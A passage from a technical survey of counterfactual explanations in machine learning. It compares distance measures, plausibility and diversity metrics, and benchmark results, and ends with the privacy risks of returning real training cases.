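| L2-closest: (1.05, 0.94) | 2 | 1.99 | 1.412 | 1.05 |
| Plausible: (1, 1) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.414 | 1.00 |

Moving from the L1-closest point to the plausible one raises L1 from 1.9 to 2.0 and L0 from 1 to 2, but lowers L2 from 1.9 to 1.41. A study that minimised L1 and reported L2 would therefore seem to show that requiring plausibility brings counterfactuals closer. The inequality still holds, because the plausible point is slightly farther away in L2 than the L2-closest point. Under L∞, the plausible point is the closest counterfactual, so requiring plausibility does not increase the distance.

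The choice of distance measure sometimes matters little on real data. *NICE* (2021), which introduces a method that starts from the nearest real case, compares ten algorithms under L1 and L2, each with two ways of scaling the features. All the correlations between these four measures exceed 0.9, but a version of its method and another tool, WIT, each scored significantly better on the version of L1 that it was designed to minimise. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, states in its catalogue of evaluation measures that the choice of distance has a significant effect on results. These findings are compatible because the four measures in *NICE* are similar and do not include L0 or percentile shift.

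### Earth mover's distance

When an input is a distribution, L0, L1 and L2 may not reflect how far its mass has moved. For example, a distribution over four ordered bins with all its mass in bin 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0). Moving the mass to bin 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and moving it to bin 4 gives (0, 0, 0, 1). In both cases two entries change by 1 each, so L0 and L1 are both 2 and L2 is about 1.41.

Earth mover's distance distinguishes the two cases. If one distribution is piles of earth and the other is the desired piles, each way of moving the earth has a total, found by multiplying each amount moved by the distance it travels and adding the results. The earth mover's distance is the smallest such total. It is 1 for the move to bin 2 and 3 for the move to bin 4. For ordered bins, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. These totals are 1, 1, 1,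 1 at the start, 0, 1, 1, 1 after the short move and 0, 0, 0, 1 after the long one.

If one treats a factual and its counterfactual as single points, there is only one way to move the mass, and the earth mover's distance is simply the ordinary distance between them. It becomes useful when the input is spread out, like the brightness of an image over its pixels. Freiesleben lists it among the distances that adversarial-example researchers adopted because it is closer to human perception. It is also useful for comparing sets of cases, and there its meaning depends on the sets:

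- Between factuals and their counterfactuals, it measures proximity.
- Between counterfactuals and real cases of the desired class, it measures plausibility.

A method that leaves every refused applicant unchanged scores perfectly on proximity but probably poorly on plausibility. Replacing each applicant with a randomly chosen approved one gives high plausibility but poor proximity.

A distance between sets also ignores which counterfactual belongs to which person. Suppose two refused applicants at 0 and 10 on some scale receive counterfactuals at 11 and 1, respectively. The earth mover's distance uses the matching with the smallest average movement, which pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so the distance is 1. But the two applicants would have to move 10 units on average to reach their own counterfactuals. The earth mover's distance can never exceed the average individual distance, but it can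 be much smaller.

### Distributional counterfactual explanations

Cao and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) use this kind of distance to explain a model's behaviour on a whole group. Their method looks for an altered set of inputs that stays close to the original set while moving the model's outputs towards a target distribution. It measures closeness with the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares the distance each piece of mass travels, so the two moves in the four-bin example would count as 1 and 9. With several features, it projects the data onto many random directions, computes the distance along each and averages the results. The method accepts an altered set only if upper confidence limits on both the input distance and the output distance fall below chosen thresholds.

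Their results include this transport distance alongside changes in individual features. One comparison uses a support vector machine trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. DiCE and the new method both had an average categorical difference of 0.172 and shifted the mean number of prior offences by similar amounts, 49% and 54%. But DiCE changed the standard deviation of prior offences by 69%, compared with 2% for the new method, and had a transport distance of 0.230 rather than 0.141. The transport distance reflected a change in spread that the averages did not.

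A test on credit data again shows that the ranking of methods depends on the distance measure, as each of two methods did far better on the measure it was designed to minimise. With a neural network, the new method changed the decision for 98% of cases at a transport distance of 0.20. GLOBE, which shifts a whole group in the same direction, did so for 96% at a distance of 8.52. On a second measure, which divides features into bins and adds a penalty for each move between neighbouring bins, GLOBE scored 3.3 and the new method 22.9.

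The 2024 method needs gradients. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps its objective but needs only the model's outputs. At each step, the solver finds the cases that contribute most to the objective, tries many alterations of them and keeps the best resulting set. On COMPAS, with tree-based and other models that lack usable gradients, *DISCOVER* reached an input distance of 0.059 and an output distance of 0.141, compared with 0.067 and 0.238 for DiCE.

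The input-side distance, which Gu and colleagues write "preserves plausibility", compares the counterfactuals with the factuals. Keeping the counterfactuals near a set of real refused applicants may rule out wild values, but it does not show that the counterfactuals resemble real approved applicants.

### Diversity

When a method produces several counterfactuals, the distances between them matter too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures for explainable AI, describes two common definitions of diversity: the mean distance over all pairs of counterfactuals, and the number of pairs whose distance exceeds a threshold.

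DiCE uses a determinant instead. For k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k, it builds a k × k matrix K and minimises a combined objective:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}, \qquad \min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \ell(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight proximity and diversity. The objective contains no plausibility term. The original version of DiCE minimises this objective by gradient descent, then reduces the number of changed features in a separate step.

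For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so it rises more slowly as they move farther apart. If two of three counterfactuals are identical, the determinant is 0, even when the third is far enough away to make the mean pairwise distance large.

Adding a counterfactual cannot raise the determinant under L1 or L2, so scores for sets of different sizes are not comparable. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), a study of counterfactuals for a clustering algorithm, reports that a competing method often scored below 0.1 despite generating many counterfactuals, and attributes the low scores to that method's choice of distance. The large number of counterfactuals may also have lowered the scores.

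Diversity conflicts with proximity under any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. If two counterfactuals are d apart, then

$$d = d(c_1, c_2) \;\le\; d(c_1, x) + d(x, c_2)$$

so at least one of them is d/2 or more from the factual. Averaging over all pairs shows that the mean distance from the factual is at least half the mean pairwise distance, however many counterfactuals there are. The same bound applies to L0. If each of two counterfactuals changes at most two features, they can differ from each other in at most four. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, observed this conflict in practice. When they removed the part of their method that selects which features to change, the counterfactuals were still diverse, but they altered many more features.

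A plausibility requirement makes the conflict worse because it leaves the counterfactuals fewer directions in which to spread out. In the example above, where the model approves when x₁ + 0.9x₂ reaches 1.9, suppose the applicant wants two counterfactuals an L2 distance of 2 apart. Without the requirement, they can lie on the boundary, on either side of the L2-closest point, each 1.73 from the applicant. If both must lie on the line of real cases, where x₁ equals x₂, the nearer one is at least 1.41 away and the farther one at least 3.41.

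*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets and reports the same pattern. Its method, DANCE, had the best plausibility scores, but plausibility often reduced diversity, especially where strong relationships between variables kept them from changing independently.

### Averages that leave out the hard cases

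A method can have a lower average distance because it finds no counterfactuals for the people who need large changes. Suppose the closest counterfactual is at a distance of 1 for five of ten applicants and at a distance of 5 for the other five. A method that finds all ten has an average distance of 3. Another method finds counterfactuals only for the first five applicants, each at a distance of 1.5. Averaged over valid counterfactuals, its distance is half that of the first method, even though it gives five applicants a more distant counterfactual and the other five none.

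Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem in their results. Their method trains a network to produce counterfactuals, using only the explained model's predictions as feedback. On Adult, 98.6% of its counterfactuals were valid, with an average L1 distance of 0.19 on the numerical features. An older method, LORE, had an average of 0.11, but only 18% of its counterfactuals were valid. We cannot tell from these figures which method was closer for the same person.

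Comparing only the people for whom both methods succeed would fix the ten-applicant example, but Samoilescu and colleagues explain that it can also mislead. For example, a method that always changes just one feature succeeds only where a single change is enough, so the shared cases are the ones that suit it best, and the comparison leaves out everyone else.

Cao and colleagues exclude from their comparisons any method that changes the decision in 80% of cases or fewer. This cut-off is blunt, since it removed DiCE from one test at 79.6%. But it guards against another distortion, which arises when a study's average distance includes cases where the decision did not change. On the same credit data, AReS, a rule-based method, had a transport distance that rounded to zero because it barely changed the inputs, and it altered only 2% of decisions.

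One could instead treat a failure as an infinite distance and report the share of people who have a valid counterfactual within each distance. In the ten-applicant example, the exact method finds valid counterfactuals for half of the applicants within a distance of 1 and for all of them within 5. The other method finds none within 1 and covers at most half of the applicants at any distance. Current practice is still simpler. For example, *FlowCF* (October 2026) reports validity but averages sparsity and proximity over valid counterfactuals only.

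This selection effect can hide how much distance a plausibility requirement adds. A method with such a requirement is most likely to fail for people whose realistic alternatives are far away, and leaving those people out lowers its average distance.

### A distance derived from the data

If realistic changes look large only because L1 and L2 ignore correlations between features, a different distance might remove the conflict. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. They treat the factual and the counterfactual as two draws from the same data distribution, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the draws are correlated.

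The resulting objective measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the counterfactual to the point m = αx + (1 − α)μ, which lies between the factual x and the average case μ. Writing ‖v‖²_Σ for vᵀΣ⁻¹v, one can expand it as

$$\lVert x' - m \rVert_\Sigma^2 = \alpha \lVert x' - x \rVert_\Sigma^2 + (1-\alpha)\lVert x' - \mu \rVert_\Sigma^2 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\lVert x - \mu \rVert_\Sigma^2$$

The first term measures the counterfactual's distance from the factual, the second is the quantity that a Gaussian density threshold limits, and the last does not depend on the counterfactual. Minimising the new distance therefore means minimising a weighted sum of distance from the factual and implausibility. These two aims still conflict, and α determines the trade-off between them.

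In their experiments, Williams and colleagues put the new distance into four existing methods on four datasets, with each method tuned to succeed at least 99% of the time, which largely rules out selection by validity. To assess plausibility, they recorded how many of a counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours had the desired label. This share rose in all 16 comparisons, and the reported L2 distance rose in 15. With Wachter and colleagues' method on Adult, the share of agreeing neighbours went from 5.8% to 11.5%, which is still low, and L2 went from 0.009 to 0.018. The largest single change fell from 0.081 to 0.069, so the new distance spread the change over more of the features. (A true L2 distance cannot be smaller than the largest change, so the L2 figures are probably squared, in which case the distance itself grew by about 40%.)

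The only exception for L2 was FACE on a dataset of rice grains, where the distance fell from 0.691 to 0.258. FACE searches for a path through neighbouring real cases and does not directly minimise the L2 distance to the factual, so defining neighbours differently can lead it to a nearer endpoint.

Mahalanobis distance puts some realistic changes closer to the original input, because it counts a joint change in correlated features as a short move. Some latent-space methods likewise measure distance along paths through the data. In the earlier lending example, the approved input nearest in Mahalanobis distance already met the plausibility cap. But the distance is shorter only because the measure redefines what counts as near. Income and savings rise together across applicants, so raising both counts as a small step, yet an applicant who follows that advice still has to save the money.

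## Measuring realism, and why the measures disagree

Measuring proximity requires the factual, the counterfactual and a distance function, while measuring plausibility also requires a standard for what real cases look like. Researchers have based that standard on nearest neighbours, density estimates, autoencoders and extra classifiers. These standards often conflict, so moving a counterfactual further from the factual to make it more realistic may improve its score on one plausibility measure but not another.

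### Distance to real cases

The simplest measure is the distance from the counterfactual x′ to the nearest training case:

$$\min_{x_i \in X} d(x', x_i)$$

X can hold all the training cases or only those of the desired class. The measure has the same problems of units and scaling as d. A point near any single record also scores as realistic, even if that record contains a typing error. Averaging the distance over many cases of the desired class reduces the influence of one bad record, but an empty region can then score as well as a populated one. If half of the approved applicants are at 0 on some scale and half at 10, the average distance to them is 5 at both of those points and also at the midpoint, where there are no approved applicants.

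A raw distance doesn't show whether a gap is unusual. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore divide it by the local spacing of the data. Let a be the nearest training case that belongs to the desired class and that the model classifies correctly. Their criterion is

$$P(x') = \frac{d(x', a)}{\min_{x_i \neq a} d(a, x_i)}$$

where x_i ranges over the other correctly classified cases of that class. A value near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as far from a as a is from its own nearest neighbour. On a two-feature version of the iris data, one person-sized gap looked very different from another: for the same flower, a counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82, while one from HCLS scored 12.98. HCLS looks for the input with the highest probability of another class within a distance limit, which can lead it far from any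 data. Most of its counterfactuals (86.7%) scored between 0 and 3, but some scored about 14.

The ratio depends on just two real cases, and if a has an exact duplicate, the denominator is zero. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses k neighbours instead. Let d_k(o) be the distance from a real case o to its k-th nearest neighbour, and let N_k(p) be the k real cases nearest to a point p. The calculation has three steps:

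$$\text{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\, d(p, o)\}$$

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p, o)\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the larger of two distances: the ordinary distance between them, and the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour. The local density of p (lrd) is one divided by the average reachability distance from p to its neighbours. The local outlier factor divides the neighbours' average local density by that of p, so a value near 1 is normal and a high value marks an outlier.

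Suppose the approved applicants earn £30,000, £31,000, £32,000, £33,000, £60,000, £70,000, £80,000 and £90,000. Counterfactual incomes of £38,000 and £65,000 are both £5,000 from the nearest approved applicant's income. With k = 2, the average reachability distance is £5,500 for the £38,000 counterfactual and £1,500 for each of its two neighbours, so its local outlier factor is 3.7. For the £65,000 counterfactual and both its neighbours, the average is £15,000, so the factor is 1. With k = 1, the factor is the larger of 1 and P, where P is the counterfactual's distance to the nearest approved income divided by that income's distance to its own nearest neighbour.

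A counterfactual among a few scattered, unusual records can look normal because the comparison is local. The result also depends on k, which has no natural value.

### Density, and the choice of cases

A density estimate uses all the cases at once. The kernel density estimate adds up a small bump K of width h around each of n training cases:

$$\hat{p}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x' - x_i)$$

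Researchers usually report the logarithm of the estimated density, because densities become extremely small when there are many features. If the bandwidth h is too small, only near-copies of training cases look realistic. If it is too large, the estimate assigns high density to real gaps in the data. Recording income in pence instead of pounds also lowers every log-density by log 100, or about 4.6, so scores from differently prepared datasets are not comparable.

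The densest point may not resemble a real case either. With 100 independent, standardised Gaussian features, the squared distance of a real case from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The mean has the highest density, yet almost no real case lies near it. A method's counterfactuals can therefore have better density scores than real cases.

DFKI's catalogue notes that density estimates and outlier detectors can use either the full dataset or only the desired class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) illustrates the difference with a house worth less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor area might raise the model's valuation above that figure. The altered house is close to the full dataset but unlike the houses that are actually worth more than £500,000.

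Suppose that 100 of 1,000 houses are worth more than £500,000, and that the model wrongly predicts that every small four-bedroom house is worth more than that.

| Counterfactual | Houses like it | Of these, worth over £500,000 | Share of all houses | Share of houses over £500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, four bedrooms | 100 | 2 | 10% | 2% |
| Large, four bedrooms | 50 | 45 | 5% | 45% |

The small house is twice as typical as the large one when judged against all the data, but the large house is more than 22 times as typical when judged against the desired class alone. The result also depends on whether the houses are classified by their real values or by the model's valuations. If the model's valuations are used, all 100 small houses enter the desired class and the model's mistake looks realistic. Laugel and colleagues' criterion avoids this by using only correctly classified cases.

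### A path to real cases

A counterfactual can lie near real cases even if its prediction is an artifact of the model. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterfactual as justified only if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of its new class, and the model makes the same prediction all along that path. With query access, one can check only separate points, so Laugel and colleagues accept a chain of points that all receive the same prediction, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

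To find out how often this fails, they sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. They clustered the points that received that other class, then searched further out to see whether each cluster connected to a real case. They trained random forests on four datasets and a support vector machine on one of them. Between 29% and 81% of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The percentage was highest for criminal recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. For iris flowers, 41% of the cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, but the average share was only 0.05%.

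Laugel and colleagues then ran three explanation methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the methods' counterfactuals were justified. Growing Spheres, which looks for the smallest L2 change, never did better than LORE, which looks for the fewest changed features. They suggest that a method can improve connectedness by allowing counterfactuals to be farther from the original case.

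Connectedness is a weaker requirement than plausibility. A logistic regression model has no unjustified counterfactuals, because its approved region is a single piece that contains real approved cases, so even an applicant with minus ten years of work experience could pass the test. Dense sampling also becomes impractical with many features, and the authors leave high-dimensional data to later work.

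### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on real cases, it tends to rebuild similar inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² can measure implausibility. But an autoencoder trained on all classes has the same weakness as a density estimate fitted to all classes. In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise, a classifier labels a handwritten 5 with a few altered pixels as a 3, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as a clear 5.

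They therefore propose two scores that use separate autoencoders for the original class y and the new class y′:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{y'}(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - AE_{y}(x') \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert AE_{y'}(x') - AE(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values of both IM1 and IM2 are better. A low IM1 means the new class's autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the old class's does. A low IM2 means the new class's autoencoder and the general one reconstruct it similarly. The unconvincing 3 had an IM1 of 1.81, compared with 1.04 for a more convincing 6.

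*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows that both scores can mislead. Some classes are easier to rebuild than others, which can skew IM1. When a method turned a 1 into a 7 and into a 0, the 7 had an IM1 twice as good, although the two images looked about equally realistic. An almost completely black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, probably because it contained so little to rebuild.

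IM2 also depends on the pixel encoding. A black pixel adds 0.5 to the denominator if the values run from −0.5 to 0.5, and nothing if they run from 0 to 1. When Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same images under both encodings, with retrained autoencoders, one method's IM2 was 0.0017 under one encoding and 0.0147 under the other. Comparing scores from papers with different encodings could therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

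### Labels from neighbours and from a second classifier

Another approach is to check whether the real cases around a counterfactual receive the same decision. For n counterfactuals, with f giving the decision as 0 or 1, the agreement of the k nearest neighbours is

$$\text{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{x_j \in N_k(x'_i)} \bigl|f(x'_i) - f(x_j)\bigr|$$

Scoring a counterfactual by the share of its nearest neighbours that got the desired outcome requires training cases and query access to the model. The score ignores how far away those neighbours are, so an applicant with an impossible income of £10 billion would score 1 if the five highest real earners all got loans. A counterfactual that copies a real person near the decision boundary may score much lower.

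*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software library for comparing methods, reports this score with k = 5. For a neural network on the Adult census data, two versions of FACE scored 0.65 and 0.60, even though FACE returns real cases, which are at distance zero from the data. DiCE, whose objective has no plausibility term, scored 0.71. CLUE and REVISE, which search through a generative model to keep counterfactuals realistic, scored 0.82 and 0.20.

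One can also ask a second classifier, o, trained for the same task. Hvilshøj and colleagues call the share of counterfactuals on which it agrees with the explained model the oracle score:

$$\text{Oracle} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = o(x'_i)\bigr]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a tiny adversarial change usually exploits the weaknesses of one model, so it should not fool a different one. But some adversarial changes fool several models, and two classifiers can agree about an input that could never occur. The score also depends on the choice of second classifier. In the test with two pixel encodings, agreement on the same counterfactuals was 73% with one and 48% with another.

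The Label Variation Score, proposed for data with several labels per image, uses a separate classifier for each label. Adding make-up to a photograph should change the predictions for make-up and perhaps lipstick, but not the prediction for smiling.

### Tiny changes with good scores

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested these measures on three methods that differ greatly in how much they change an image. The gradient method, which follows Wachter and colleagues, makes small, often invisible changes. The prototype method, from Van Looveren and Klaise, also pulls the image towards typical cases of another class. The third method uses an invertible neural network that both classifies and generates images. Judging by eye, Hvilshøj and colleagues found its counterfactuals the most realistic.

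They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure for image generators. It represents each image by the internal activations of a neural network, then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of two sets of images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \text{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\bigr)$$

Like the earth mover's distance to real data, FID measures a whole set of counterfactuals rather than individual ones. The table gives results for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces). The distance is the sum of L1 and L2. Lower is better in every column except the last.

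| Dataset | Method | Distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73% |
| MNIST | Prototype | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 38% |
| MNIST | Invertible network | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 147.0 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 83% |
| CelebA-HQ | Prototype | 344.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 33% |
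| CelebA-HQ | Invertible network | 684.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 90% |

On MNIST, the gradient method had the best FID although its digits were hard to recognise as the new class. FID was calculated between the counterfactuals and the original test images, so a method that left every image unchanged would score zero. On the faces, the realistic method had the best FID, but IM1 and IM2 hardly differed between methods and were slightly better for the gradient method. Only the second classifier's scores were best for the invertible network on both datasets.

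The realistic images were also four to six times as far from the originals as the gradient method's. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of realism on distance, because the invertible network explained its own predictions while the other two methods explained a separate classifier. The paper also introduces a dataset in which a few coloured pixels determine the class and the digit is irrelevant. On this dataset, the invertible network had the best realism scores and the shortest distance, since a realistic counterfactual only has to change those pixels.

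### Disagreement across methods and target classes

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested five methods on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used nine network architectures and tried to turn each of 100 images into every other class. To IM1 and IM2 they added the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and training images of the new class, for which higher is better. (They call this measure "implausibility", although a high value means the opposite.)

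Their new measure is Moran's index, a statistic from geography that shows whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels of brightness v_i and average brightness v̄, it is

$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(v_i - \bar{v})(v_j - \bar{v})}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}$$

The weight w_ij is 1 if pixels i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Two neighbours that are both brighter or both darker than average raise the index, and a bright pixel next to a dark one lowers it. Large smooth areas give values near 1, and random noise gives values near 0. A checkerboard gives −1 if only pixels that share an edge are neighbours. Kareem and colleagues also count diagonal neighbours, which are the same colour in a checkerboard, so their index for a checkerboard is close to 0.

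In one example, a 7 had an index of 0.72. One method's attempt to turn it into a 3 scored 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in a corner. The index needs no training data or extra model, but it detects only this kind of fault. A smooth image of the wrong digit scores well, and so does a nearly unchanged copy of the original.

The prototype method's results show how far the measures can diverge. On MNIST it had the best average IM1, at 1.08 compared with 1.60 to 3.46 for the others. It was last on every other measure, with an IM2 of 0.25 (no other method exceeded 0.11), a structural similarity of 0.14 (the others had at least 0.50), and a Moran's index of 0.50 (the others had at least 0.68). A few extreme values probably distort the IM1 averages, since some of the standard deviations are around 10.

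Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, also show little agreement. Low IM1 and high structural similarity both indicate a better counterfactual, so if the two measures ranked counterfactuals identically, their correlation would be −1. It was 0.01 across 22,877 counterfactuals on MNIST and −0.07 across 12,353 on CIFAR-10. Moran's index and structural similarity should correlate positively, and did so weakly, at 0.26 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The authors think that even this agreement comes mainly from the prototype method, which scored badly on both measures.

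Whether a method found a counterfactual depended heavily on the target class. PIECE, a method that replaces features unusual for the new class, succeeded for 27% of image and target pairs on MNIST, but reached at least one target for 79% of images. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some failures came from time limits or software faults. Since the plausibility averages cover only successful counterfactuals, a test in which each method can use an easy target may make the method look better than it is.

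### Judging a method by its own standard

A method that optimises a plausibility measure will usually do well on that measure. For example, *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) discards every candidate that fails a threshold on the local outlier factor. Reporting that its counterfactuals pass the same threshold would confirm that the search worked, but would not be independent evidence of realism. FACE is an extreme example because it returns real cases. In the experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025), the distance from FACE's counterfactuals to the nearest real case was 0.000 on all seven datasets for which FACE gave results.

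Using an estimated density adds a further problem. The estimated log-density at any point is the true log-density plus an error, so a search for high values tends to find points where the error is large and positive, as well as points where the true density is high. A second density model of the same type, fitted to the same cases, is likely to make similar errors and so to give these points a high density too.

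Van Looveren and Klaise ran both a circular test and a more independent one. On MNIST, adding the prototype term lowered the average IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16, but some versions of their method use an autoencoder during the search, and the IM scores also come from autoencoders. On breast cancer data, they found prototypes directly among the real cases, without an autoencoder, and IM1 still fell from 2.07 to 0.94. This is better evidence, although it comes from only 19 test cases with five runs each. The later MNIST results are less favourable. The second classifier gave the same label as the first for only 38% of the prototype method's counterfactuals, and in Kareem and colleagues' tests the method came first only on IM1, which Van Looveren and Klaise had proposed themselves.

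*Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods on five datasets. It argues that current metrics give biased results for methods that ignore plausibility, and it recommends also examining counterfactuals individually. Such methods are still useful in a comparison because they provide a baseline for how much distance realism adds. It is better to keep them and change how realism is scored. An evaluator can use a different type of model from the one in the explanation method, fit it to cases that the method never saw, and score real cases of the desired class in the same way. If the counterfactuals score better than the real cases, the method has probably optimised the measure beyond the point where it reflects realism. Human judgements are another check.

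### Uncertainty instead of distance

Sokol and colleagues criticise the use of one flawed distance both to generate counterfactuals and to evaluate them. They suggest that future measures rely less on distance and more on the model's uncertainty. For this they use an ensemble, a group of z models trained for the same task. If h_i(x) gives the class probabilities from model i and H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, then

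$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\frac{1}{z}\sum_i h_i(x)\Bigr)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{z}\sum_i H\bigl(h_i(x)\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real overlap between the classes, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of data. If two models both give an applicant a 50% chance of approval, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 1% and the other 99%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 of it is epistemic. Models often disagree like this where training data is sparse, so low epistemic uncertainty could indicate a plausible counterfactual.

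This idea was tested as a way to generate counterfactuals, using ensembles of 20 neural networks on nine datasets, but the results were still evaluated mostly with distances. On bank data, the version that used only uncertainty produced counterfactuals at an average distance of 104.7 from the nearest real case. Adding a penalty on the distance from the factual reduced this to 1.2. On breast cancer data, the average distance was 780 without the penalty and 754 with it, compared with 0.8 for DiCE.

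Sokol and colleagues attribute the poor plausibility scores to the metric's reliance on distance. Given the size of the gaps, another possible cause is that models can agree with one another far from any data. They point out that a linear model becomes more certain as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even where there are no cases, so an ensemble of such models could be confident about an applicant who could not exist. The approach also needs an ensemble, but a lender's black box usually returns the output of a single model. An outsider could train an ensemble on similar data, though its uncertainty might not match that of the lender's model.

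## Searching from real cases and balancing several objectives

The simplest way to guarantee a realistic counterfactual is to return a real case. A lender can take the past applicants whom its model approves and show a refused applicant the nearest one:

$$x_{\text{real}} = \arg\min_{x_i \in X,\; f(x_i) = y'} d(x, x_i)$$

Finding the nearest approved case takes one pass through the data, works for any model, and succeeds whenever the data contain at least one such case. But this case is usually much farther from the applicant than necessary, and showing it to the applicant discloses someone else's record.

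### How far away the nearest real case is

The distance to the nearest approved case grows with the number of features. Suppose that 1,000 approved cases are spread evenly over p features, each running from 0 to 1. A box that contains one case on average has a volume of 1/1,000, so its sides have length 1,000^(−1/p). That is 0.03 for two features, 0.50 for ten and 0.71 for twenty. With ten features, a search has to cover half the range of every feature to find one approved case on average, even if a tiny change to one feature would have been enough to change the decision. Real data are clustered, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

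Dandl and colleagues compared this approach with two others in the benchmark for their software package, using six datasets and five types of model. The nearest real cases were close to the training data by design, but they changed more features on average and had the largest distances from the factual.

A real case chosen as a counterfactual may be one the model got wrong, such as an applicant it approved who later defaulted. The What-If Tool, which popularised the use of real cases, accepts any case with the desired prediction. A stricter version also requires the case's true class to be the desired one, which rules out the model's known mistakes.

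### The privacy risk

Someone who recognises a former applicant from a few details in a record can read the rest, including the applicant's debts. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. For a variant of DiCE that returns training cases, the average ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 across four datasets. It was highest on COMPAS, where many defendants share the same values on the eight features used. NICE, which combines feature values from a real case and the factual, averaged 3.0 exact matches on COMPAS and 0.76 on Adult, but almost none on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. Two gradient-based methods produced practically no matches.

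Babaei and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a given person's record was in the training data. Their attacker has only released counterfactuals and 500 reference records from the same population, with no access to the model. The attack combines six techniques developed for synthetic data, most of which check whether the counterfactuals lie unusually close to the target person. The table shows the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. ACS Income is a newer and larger version of Adult.

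| Counterfactuals from | COMPAS | HELOC | Adult | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, real training cases | 0.624 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| NICE | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| DiCE, gradient search | 0.602 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.694 | 0.495 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

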